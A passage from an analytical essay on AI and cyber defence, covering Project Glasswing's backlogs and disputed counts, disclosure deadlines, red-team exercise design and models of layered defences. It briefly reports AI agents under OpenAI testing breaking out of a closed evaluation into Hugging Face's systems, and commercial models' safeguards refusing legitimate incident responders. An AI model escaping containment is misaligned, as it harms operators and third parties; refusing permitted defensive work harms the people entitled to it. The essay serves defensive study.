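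The largest backlog is at the confirmation stage. By November, about 28,000 possible flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported, and Anthropic says human review limits the rate of the whole process. There is also a backlog in reporting, as the firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are still unreported because nobody has had time to write them up.

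The third queue consists of reported flaws waiting for maintainers to fix them. Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the flaws reported to them, leaving nearly 4,500 without a known fix. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the first two queues but lengthen this one. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and by May several had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

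In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to repair on average. The typical flaw probably takes longer. The average can include only flaws already repaired, and the project was less than two months old, so it left out slower repairs. By then, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

### Disputes about the counts

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the early data, since almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Publishing those details would help attackers exploit the unpatched flaws. As a partial solution, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in a ledger, so that anyone can check the details against it when they are released. A match proves only that Anthropic had written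 the finding down by the time it published the fingerprint, not that the finding was important.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, assesses the later data more harshly. It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, with just 15 new fixes since September, while the dashboard showed 629 fixes. Garrity's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Between the two analyses, the dashboard's count grew by 208 and the ledger's by 15. The ledger seems to lag badly, which makes it a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. Anthropic could settle the matter by reconciling its two lists. Even on the higher count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

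VulnCheck also asks how 94% of the reviewed findings can be valid when the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. This is possible largely because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The 94% therefore measures how often Claude is right about the code in the reviewed sample, not how often a report tells maintainers something new that they need to act on. In November, Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, which lowered three of those totals, including the number reported.

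Claude is also weak at rating severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In May, the outside firms confirmed that rating for 62% of the flaws Claude had called high or critical. Exaggerated ratings do harm in a crowded queue because they move minor flaws ahead of serious ones.

In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who ask for it and leaves the checking to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still awaiting a decision, so he had rejected 76% of those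 decided. Experts have examined curl for many years, so other projects may well get a better yield. But the result gives some idea of the checking that the outside firms had been doing and that volunteers otherwise have to do themselves.

So far, VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers used two of them. It takes the low number as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, since attackers ignore most flaws. But the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded and flaws were fixed before attackers could use them. Victims also don't always notice or disclose how attackers got in, so the count may miss some cases.

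### Owners who can repair their own code

The queues are much shorter where one organisation finds the flaws, maintains the software and distributes it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Businesses patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference from the open-source work largely to these businesses repairing their own code.

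This comparison suggests that the model's skill at finding flaws is no longer the main constraint. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code, can test a repair against the rest of the browser, and can send it to users in the next version, while a volunteer with a day job may have only knowledge of the code. Anthropic intends to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

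Automated repair helps with only part of the work. Anthropic tries to include a proposed patch with each report, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the patch breaks something else. The agents in the Balassone study failed at this step, though they had only 15 minutes and a weaker model. The DARPA finalists did better because they could run each repair against a set of tests before submitting it. Many older programs have few tests, and a realistic test of equipment such as a factory controller may require a second machine.

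Installing the patch is the least visible stage. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fixed version is released, but warns that this doesn't guarantee the fix is widely installed. Releasing a patch can even increase the danger for anyone who delays installing it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

### Shorter deadlines for secret flaws

People who find software flaws usually wait about 90 days before publishing them, which assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic reports more rediscoveries but gives no rate. Garrity provides some outside evidence, having found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers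 had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The effect on the deadline is easy to work out. If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is *r* in each month, and the months are independent, then the chance that somebody finds it within *m* months is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If a flaw has a 2% chance of being rediscovered each month, it has about a 6% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days and a 2% chance within 30 days. If the monthly chance is 20%, the figures are about 49% and 20%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a deadline that was sensible when discoveries were rare and slow can become dangerous when many people run the same kind of search.

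For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will therefore set a disclosure deadline of 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. Software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, can get a separate schedule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, is shortening its deadline more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Google will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

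Deadlines don't increase the number of maintainers available to fix flaws. If a volunteer can't finish a patch in 30 days, publication alerts users and attackers at the same time, and only some users can protect themselves without a patch. Many serious flaws have already passed even the 90-day limit. Anthropic is giving their maintainers 30 more days before it publishes, which will be an early test of whether pressure leads to repairs or only to a longer public list of unpatched flaws. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so most of the 28,000 in the first queue are unaffected for now.

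### When safeguards stopped the responders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed evaluation and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, so it falls outside the definition of catastrophic misuse, but the defenders would have faced the same problem with a human attacker. The training organisation SANS reports that Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. The responders then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

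Eylam Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, give the same account and add that the open-weight model helped the team reconstruct more than 17,000 attacker actions in hours, which could have taken days by hand. They also report that Hugging Face recommended that organisations vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Both accounts appear to rest on Hugging Face's disclosure, so neither independently confirms the other. Both sources also had something to sell, since Milner and Weinberger work for the security company Echo and SANS was announcing a panel discussion on the subject.

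The refusals are plausible, because a filter that checks only the text of a request cannot distinguish a responder examining an attack from a person planning one. It is less clear how much harm they did. Neither account includes the names of the commercial models, the number of refused requests or an estimate of the delay, and the investigation still produced a detailed reconstruction within hours. But Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope, because its business is hosting open-weight models and it had staff who could set one up during a crisis. A hospital or a water company might have had no alternative to the commercial models.

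Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and details of the company's systems on the company's own computers, which even a commercial model without safeguards would not have done. The solution depended on an open-weight model, which attackers can use just as freely. Restricting such models would therefore also hurt defenders, and that harm would be left out of an assessment that considered only misuse.

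Anthropic has since extended what it offers defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) distinguishes between access to the model and access to its results. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest fixes for the flaws it lists, but a person must approve each fix, and customers can't give the model other instructions. Security companies can build the model into their products on similar terms. The reasoning is that someone who receives only a patch or an alert has little opportunity to steer the model towards an attack.

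People who need to question the model directly can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. In August the company planned to add some access to the stronger Mythos models. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for computing to scan code and draft patches, but the November counts suggest that maintainers' time is scarcer than computing.

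Hugging Face's responders needed to analyse logs from an attack in progress, so a code scan would not have helped them. Approval for weaker safeguards might have helped if the company had obtained it beforehand, because applying during a break-in is of little use. Small organisations with no security staff are among the least likely to apply in advance. Some of the planned partner products cover incident response, and would suit organisations that can't run a model themselves.

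### Better software later, unpatched systems now

Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the end, because developers will be able to find flaws before they release a program, so less faulty code will reach users. The Firefox result and the AI Cyber Challenge, where machines repaired most of the flaws they found, support this view. Defenders also have advantages that outside attackers cannot count on, including the full source code, permission to test at any hour and the power to change the program.

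The opposing view is that attackers don't need new flaws when so many systems still contain old ones. A patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed, and AI shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a known flaw into a working attack. When Anthropic reviewed Claude's 2025 contest results, it also expected defenders to face starker challenges in the near term, and in May 2026 it described the period when flaws are found quickly but patched slowly as a source of new risks. The two views are therefore compatible, and they differ mostly on how long the dangerous period will last and which systems will remain vulnerable.

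The period could be short for a browser or a large cloud service, because the owner controls the code and can quickly deliver a repair to nearly everyone. The long-run case is much weaker for software that volunteers maintain, and weakest for machines that operators can't easily stop or update, such as those in power stations and hospitals. Attacks on these machines could also do the most damage to society. The national share of computers that are patched would be a misleading measure, because an attacker can choose the target.

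The long-run view also requires the supply of flaws to shrink. Claude had flagged 26,153 possible flaws by early September and 37,966 by early November. Some of the increase may come from newly scanned projects and better models, so it doesn't prove that the supply is endless, but there is no sign yet of a decline. AI also writes a growing share of new code. Defenders' queues will eventually get shorter if that code is more secure than what people write, but if models repeat the same mistakes in thousands of programs, one discovery could expose all of them to attack. A better measure of progress than the number of flaws found would be how many serious flaws remain unrepaired on machines in use, and for how long, but the public Glasswing figures don't include this.

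## How the format of an exercise shapes what defenders produce

The blue teams in Arizona produced a few ideas, while the people defending DNA orders repaired software. This difference is partly due to how organisers set up the exercises. The table compares six cases from 2017 to 2026, and its last column gives the maturity of what the defenders produced (idea, plan, prototype or deployed).

| Case | Who took part | Time for red and blue | Order | Judge | Did red have to show that the attack works? | Could blue try again? | Most mature countermeasure |
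|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona workshop | About 40 researchers and policy experts | 15 minutes each per topic | Blue, then red | None | No | Only in open discussion | Idea |
| Trials of AI help with biology (RAND's planning study and the laboratory trial) | 12 planning cells; 153 novices | Red: seven weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions. Blue: none | Red only | Expert panel; laboratory staff | Yes, on paper or with a harmless virus | No blue team | None |
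| RAND and Helena workshops | 22 specialists, then 15 | Red: none. Blue: three days | Blue only | None, but the second group reviewed the first group's proposals | No red team | Yes, once | Plan |
| Repair of DNA-order screening | Microsoft-led team and makers of screening software | Ten months of joint work | Red, then blue | Test results | Partly: designs got past the software, but nobody made a toxin | Yes | Deployed |
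| Anthropic's filter competitions | Outside red-teamers (183 in the first round) and Anthropic's researchers | Red: two months in the first round. Blue: no fixed limit | Blue, then red, then blue again | Mainly blue's automated grader | Yes, with answers from the model | Yes, repeatedly | Deployed |
| Project Glasswing | Claude and the maintainers of software | Red: no fixed limit. Blue: usually 90 days before publication | Red, then blue | Security firms, for some of the findings | Partly: the firms confirmed flaws, not whole attacks | Yes | Deployed |

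In the three cases with a deployed countermeasure, the attackers worked on real software, and the defenders could change it and try again. None of the other three cases had both features. But the successful defences were also all software, and the people repairing them had access to the code. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject.

A better comparison is between Arizona and the RAND and Helena workshops, because all of them involved only discussion. The later groups had more time and were asked for practical details, and they got one level further. They also had nine more years of research to draw on, so the format may not explain all of the progress. Still, a poor format could plausibly explain why a discussion stops at an idea, but not why it stops at a plan, since discussion alone can't produce anything beyond a plan.

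### One attack against every attack

A red team needs only one plausible attack, but organisers often ask the blue team for an answer to a whole class of attacks. Besides the autonomous malware that Fisher presented, the Origins Project programme for the Arizona cyber session described defensive programs that mistake an administrator's maintenance work for an intrusion, small criminal groups with expert hacking tools, a self-sustaining cyberwar that cripples the internet, and AI that tricks employees into revealing passwords. The discussion questions asked for ways to address the "key threats ahead" and for concrete proposals on best practice. Red could pick any one of these threats. Blue spoke first, so it had to guess which one Red would pick or divide its 15 minutes among all of them.

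Simple arithmetic shows how much harder the general task is. Suppose there are ten unrelated routes, and blue has a 90% chance of finding a working defence for each. The chance that it blocks all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If all ten attack routes pass through one chokepoint that the blue team has a 90% chance of defending, it has a 90% chance of blocking all of them. Asking the blue team to find a chokepoint therefore gives it a much more manageable job than asking it how to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks.

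Anthropic's competitions reversed the usual burden by requiring attackers to find a single method that worked on every question. In the public demonstration of February 2025, 339 people got past at least one question and four got past all eight. Counting any leak as a win for red would give hundreds of failures in a week from the same conversations that gave four under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic's rule makes sense if a weapon requires many correct answers, but much less sense if one answer supplies the only piece an attacker lacks. The imbalance between red and blue depends partly on the scoring rule, so organisers should justify their choice of rule before the exercise starts.

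### Who has the last word

In a fixed programme, the side that speaks last has an advantage because nobody has time to answer it. In the Arizona cyber session, blue could answer red's suggestion of hiding behind a video game only in the open discussion, where it had to compete with everyone else in the room. Krauss and his co-organisers had not asked anyone to check whether blue's idea held up.

The stopping point matters just as much when exercises last for days or years. If Anthropic's public demonstration had ended after five days instead of seven, nobody would have got past all eight questions. If the DNA-screening work had ended with the ricin test in 2023, it would have looked like a complete defeat for the defenders. It ended after a repair instead, and its best-known result is the 97% detection rate. How to interpret such a figure depends on which side moved last and whether the other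 side had a response it never got to try.

Project Glasswing is a problem for this explanation. The maintainers move last and have weeks or months to respond, yet by November 2026 they had released repairs for only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Moving last does little to help a volunteer who has no time to work on repairs. The Arizona blue team, by contrast, might have answered the point about the video game with a few more minutes.

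### An objection takes a sentence

A short panel favours whichever side only has to find fault. When four people share 15 minutes, each has less than four minutes to speak. That is plenty of time to point out that an attacker could hide, but very little to explain what a detector would measure, where it would go and how many false alarms its operators would have to tolerate. In Arizona, the format favoured the red team, whose instructions allowed it to argue simply that a defence was unlikely to work.

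A short exercise on a real system can produce more than a long argument. The AI agents in the Balassone matches also had 15 minutes, and in 25 of 46 cases the defending agent repaired at least one flaw, though it often broke something else. Agents type faster than people, but they could also try a repair on the machine without first persuading anyone that it would work.

Players in RAND's crisis games produced only ideas even though nobody was there to raise objections, which also fits the explanation badly. But they were asked to advise a president, not to design anything. People in an exercise mostly produce what the organisers ask for, so removing the critics doesn't help much if nobody asks for a design.

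In May 2017, three months after the red-and-blue workshop, Arizona State University hosted Threatcasting West with the Army Cyber Institute. Participants imagined threats ten years ahead and then considered how to identify, track, disrupt, mitigate and recover from them. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. In this format, participants work from a threat to actions at several stages of an attack, which the red-and-blue panels did not require. Its weakness is that participants responded to threats they had invented themselves, so they could choose ones they knew how to answer.

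### Starting from a disaster that has already happened

The Arizona organisers fixed one bad outcome for each topic before the teams met. Business planners use a similar technique called a premortem, which Klein popularised in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A project team assumes that its project has already failed and explains what went wrong. Klein hoped this would make it safe for people with doubts to speak up.

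The research behind the technique is less conclusive than its popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for outcomes by 30%, and credited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature "thin" and notes that this study is the only research Klein's article cites. Mitchell and her colleagues separately varied whether the event participants explained was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Timing made little difference, but certainty had a large effect. People gave longer explanations for certain events, and more of their reasons took the form of specific incidents.

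The instruction to treat the outcome as a fact seems to be what helps, and the imagined trip through time may be unnecessary. Longer explanations are not necessarily more correct. This may not matter much to a red team, which can discard the bad reasons later, but it matters a great deal to anyone estimating risk.

Later work supports the narrower claim that premortems make people less confident in a plan. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu epidemic in one of five ways, and the premortem lowered confidence more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Klein was helping to test his own method, so independent evidence is useful. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, also found that the technique reduced overconfidence, but it led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather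 or bad luck, instead of their own skill and effort. A blue team with the same habit would attribute a successful attack to the attacker's skill and overlook its own mistakes, such as failing to install an update.

There is also some evidence from practice. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Its reviewers were enthusiastic about how well the premortems brought out risks. However, the reviewers came from the same industry, and a project team can list many risks without reducing any of them.

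A premortem helps red teams more than blue teams because it produces ways a defence could fail. Blue teams could reverse the method by assuming that the attack took place and failed, then explaining what stopped it. RAND's players did something similar when they worked backwards from a crisis to find what could have prevented it. If treating a disaster as certain makes people give more specific reasons for it, treating a successful defence as certain may do the same, but nobody seems to have tested this with blue teams.

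### Detail makes a threat feel likelier

A fixed outcome also distorts judgements of probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students what share of deaths result from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% for the whole category and 53% when students estimated accidents, homicide and other causes separately. Splitting a category into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten.

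Unpacking sometimes makes an estimate more accurate. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so unpacking moved the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural causes further from it. A day spent unpacking the ways AI could cause a disaster will probably raise everyone's estimate of the danger, whether that estimate started too low or too high. Unpacking the ways an attack could fail should lower it, but in Arizona that side of the argument was much less detailed.

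A scenario also links events into a chain, and each added link makes the whole chain less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second event can't be more probable than the first, but the forecasters rated it about three times as likely (0.47% against 0.14%). If a red team presents an attack with five steps that each have an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵), but an audience that found every step believable will tend to guess much higher.

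The Arizona workshop chose its scenarios by having participants compete to submit the worst cases, which probably strengthened the effect. Krauss chaired the board of sponsors of the organisation that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. In the article that TechCentral republished, he said some of what he saw at the workshop had "informed" his thinking about moving the clock closer to midnight. He also thought some apparent cataclysms might turn out to be fine. Nobody at the workshop was assigned to estimate how likely any of the scenarios was.

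### Schneier's objection to movie plots

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in his 2005 essay *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* that governments waste money when they defend against vivid, specific scenarios, because attackers can choose another target or method. He preferred to spend on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers choose. Similarly, a rule against games on office computers would guard against red's scenario of the video game from Arizona, but not against any other disguise.

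The usual reply to Schneier's criticism is that a specific story can expose a weakness that many attacks share. The repair of DNA screening is good evidence for this. Horvitz and Wittmann started with ricin, a highly specific, film-like choice of poison, but their test exposed a weakness that applied to other toxins, and the developers' repair covered those too. The criticism would have applied in full if the developers had only added the ricin variants to their databases.

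Organisers can check for this problem by changing the story after the blue team has answered. They might replace the state with a criminal group, the power station with a hospital, or the video game with a routine software update, and see whether the countermeasure still helps. Early warning of outbreaks, the first choice of RAND's Viral Uplift players, passes this test easily. Passing doesn't prove that a measure is worth funding, though, and an early-warning system for outbreaks does nothing about a cyberattack.

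### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Most exercises run only once or a few times, so it is hard to tell a pattern from an accident. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build very advanced AI, has a much longer record. It deals with rivalry between countries and companies, not catastrophic misuse, but it shows how people behave when they play a government that has to respond to AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, who co-wrote the study, also chaired the information session in Arizona.

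A typical game had 8 to 12 players and lasted four or five hours. Two teams played governments and two played technology companies. In each turn, which covered about two years, every team divided its research effort and devised two policies. All the teams committed to their choices before learning what the others had done, so no team could react to another's choices until the next turn. A facilitator then decided what happened, often with dice.

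Government players struggled to invent effective rules. They usually reacted to harm from products that companies had already released, and some were still busy with misinformation when other teams were close to building AI that could transform society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The fact that passive governments fell behind is therefore not strong evidence that defenders lag even with hours to think. How often players were passive is a finding about their behaviour, because they were free to propose anything they liked.

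The format may partly explain even that finding. A government limited to two policies per turn has to neglect most of its problems, and an American election every second turn distracted the US team. The facilitators also noticed that players were more creative in person than online. If the setting affects how inventive players are, a shortage of ideas in one exercise is weak evidence that good ideas don't exist.

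In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and left the games that used it out of the study. Comparing those games with the ones in the study could help show why government teams had trouble. If teams did much better when they could choose from a set of researched policies, much of the earlier trouble came from having to invent policy on the spot. If they did no better, the cause is more likely to be their incentives or the speed of events.

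In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, though many players knew the risks well. The players made this decision themselves, so the dice can't explain it. But they were near the end of a game they could win, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The result shows that knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee caution under competition, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a real company is to behave the same way.

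The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators designed the game and wrote the study from their own recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases such as "in most games" are not based on an exact count. They had also compared notes for years, so their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions. Most players were already interested in AI and its risks, and most came from Europe or North America. Games like this are good for finding out what players overlook and which situations lead to conflict, but poor for estimating how often anything would happen.

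### The cyber session in the same 85 minutes

The untested timetable below illustrates another way the Arizona organisers could have used the time for their cyber session. It takes 25 minutes from the open discussion and assumes that participants read the chair's overview beforehand.

| Minutes | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Judge | Explains the scoring |
| 10 | Red | States the attacker's resources and the steps of one route |
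| 5 | Blue | Confers in private |
| 10 | Blue | Chooses a step, then describes a countermeasure, who would operate it and what it would cost |
| 5 | Judge | Questions both teams and gives first scores |
| 10 | Red | Adapts the route without adding resources |
| 10 | Blue | Revises the countermeasure |
| 10 | Judge | Scores both teams again and lists what nobody could tell |
| 20 | Everyone | Discusses the open points and names a person to follow up each proposal |

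The judge should have had no part in the scenario. That would have excluded the six contributors to the cyber topic listed in the Origins Project programme, including Launchbury and Coleman, who were half of the red team, and Ashish Kapoor, who was on the blue team. A computer-security specialist from another topic could have judged.

Suppose that red describes a state with a skilled team and two years to prepare. Its malware has to enter an isolated network, stay hidden while it explores, choose a target without instructions, and do serious damage. Red keeps to this level of detail, and anything more sensitive goes only to the judge. The judge estimates that the four steps have a 50%, 80%, 60% and 70% chance of success. These numbers are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have worked. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

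0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

Blue could choose the first step, since the scenario describes initial access as "likely challenging". Suppose it chooses the second instead, and proposes that operators record how much computing each control computer normally does and investigate any unexplained increase. The judge thinks this would cut the malware's chance of staying hidden from 80% to 40%, which lowers the whole attack's chance of success to about 8%. In the second round, red can't bring in a video game, because its route runs through control computers where a game would be conspicuous, so it makes the malware work more slowly. The judge raises the chance of staying hidden to 60%, which brings the attack's chance of success to about 13%.

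Blue's measure therefore halved the danger against an attacker who didn't know about it, and reduced it by a quarter against one who did. The second figure is the better measure of the defence. Blue could use its last ten minutes to propose a monthly limit on total computing, which slow malware would also exceed. If the judge can't say whether that would work, the judge answers "cannot tell" and names the measurement that would settle it, such as how much the computing load on real control computers varies from month to month. This gives somebody useful work to do after the session.

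A written record of an exercise can leak, but without one nobody can follow up a countermeasure or check later whether the judge was right. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend premortems for US national-security strategy but warn that the results may leak and that participants can use them to weaken a plan. For those reasons, they ran theirs quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. Leaks are an even greater concern in an exercise on attacks. A reasonable compromise is to write down blue's proposal, the scores and the open questions, and leave out the details of red's route.

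The new timetable has drawbacks. The judge's percentages are opinions, though they look like measurements, and red may choose a route that is easy to score over one that is more dangerous. The shorter discussion also makes an unexpected remark from a lawyer or an economist less likely, and such remarks were part of the reason for bringing these people to Arizona. Blue would probably still finish with only an idea, or at best the beginnings of a plan.

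Organisers could test whether the change is worthwhile by giving the same scenario to at least a dozen groups and randomly assigning each to the old or new timetable. Outside specialists would then grade the written countermeasures without knowing which timetable each group had used. All groups would need equal preparation and would have to write down their proposals, since otherwise the grades would mostly reflect differences in note-taking.

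## Why countermeasures take longer than threats

Even with a better timetable, the blue team would have more to prove than the red team. Red can show that an attack is possible by finding one working route, while blue can show that a defence is complete only if every route fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in computer security, similarly notes that an attacker can use any software flaw the defender has not found and fixed, so the defender has to look for all of them.

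### Routes, steps and chokepoints

As in the earlier example with ten routes, defenders who are likely to block any one route may still fail to block them all. If they have a 95% chance of blocking each of 20 independent routes, their chance of blocking all 20 is only about 36%.

Routes consist of steps, though, and the defenders only have to stop the attacker at one of them. If a route has five steps and the defenders stop each with a probability of 0.3, the attacker completes the route with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With 20 such routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

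1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)²⁰ ≈ 97%

If the defenders instead stop each step with a probability of 0.6, the attacker's chance falls to about 19%. Doubling the strength of weak defences helps a great deal, but the defenders have to do it at 100 separate steps.

A chokepoint can save most of that work. Suppose every route also passes through one shared check, such as a supplier's screening, which has a 90% chance of stopping the attacker on all routes at once.

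| Defences | Chance that at least one of 20 routes succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step stopped with probability 0.3 | 97% |
| Each step stopped with probability 0.6 | 19% |
| Each step stopped with probability 0.3, plus the shared check | 10% |
| The same, but one route avoids the check | 25% |

Without the check, the defenders would have to raise the stopping probability at all 100 steps from 0.3 to about 0.65 to get down to 10%. But a single route around the check more than doubles the danger. Such routes include benchtop machines that print DNA without a supplier, and open-weight models that someone blocked by Anthropic's filters could use instead.

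Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies the same formula to computer networks:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Here *p* is the chance that a single defence fails, *n* is the number of defences an attack has to get past, *N* is the number of independent attacks, and *L* is the chance that at least one attack gets through. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time face five attacks, and the chance of a breach is 0.1%. By the same formula, 27 such defences would keep that chance at or below 0.1% against five million attacks. Lohn concludes that a few more defences can make up for an exponential increase in attacks.

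That is encouraging for defenders, but it assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failure. Lohn also models attackers who learn, and so never have to break the same defence twice. On the five-step route with a stopping probability of 0.6, an attacker who starts again after every failure needs an average of about 160 tries at individual steps to get through, while one who can resume at the step that failed needs 12 or 13.

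Attackers who learn will eventually get through any set of imperfect defences, so defenders have to detect their attempts. In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. If the defenders repair everything whenever they detect an attacker, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. A defender who detects an intrusion but takes months to fix the cause loses much of the benefit of detecting it.

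### When defences fail together

The calculations above treat steps and routes as independent, meaning that the result at one does not change the odds at another. But defences on the same route often fail for the same reason, as with the layers in RAND's strategy, and this helps the attacker.

Experimental evidence suggests that separate defences share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The problem may be worse when copies of one AI model write, defend and test software, since all the copies are likely to overlook the same things. This is a good reason to have people outside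 Anthropic check the flaws Claude finds and the patches it drafts.

Dependence between routes has the opposite effect. If the 20 routes are variations on one method and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%, not 97%. Lohn points out that today's mass attacks on a given target are often like this. A worm that fails against a network once will usually fail the next thousand times. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different, which would bring attackers closer to 97%.

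Defenders rarely know where they are between these extremes. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". To find out, they would have to run the same attacks against each layer separately and against all of them together. Anthropic can test its filters this way, but nobody can run such a test on defenses that include a treaty, a DNA supplier and a hospital.

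### Weakest links and best shots

Some defences are only as good as their worst part. If nine of ten DNA suppliers each catch 95% of dangerous orders and the tenth catches 20%, the average is 87.5%. But an attacker who knows which supplier is careless can order from it, with only a 20% chance that the order is caught.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared it with other ways in which individual efforts can add up to a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. If *xᵢ* is the contribution of person *i* and *X* is the amount that everybody gets, two of these are:

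- weakest-link: X = min xᵢ, as with a flood wall in which each landowner maintains one section
- best-shot: X = max xᵢ, as with a vaccine that only one laboratory has to invent

Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a public good under both the weakest-link and best-shot rules, but that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule. A landowner who neglects one section of the wall floods the whole valley, including their own fields, and the neighbours can't make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with groups of people and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

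Many countermeasures require somebody to invent the measure (a best shot) and then everybody to adopt it (a weakest link). One team's repair of DNA screening could serve the whole industry, but that work started only because Horvitz wanted an example for a workshop. Hirshleifer's more hopeful result for weakest links may not apply to adoption, because a supplier that skips screening saves money on every order, while the harm from an outbreak would fall almost entirely on other people.

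### When both sides invest more

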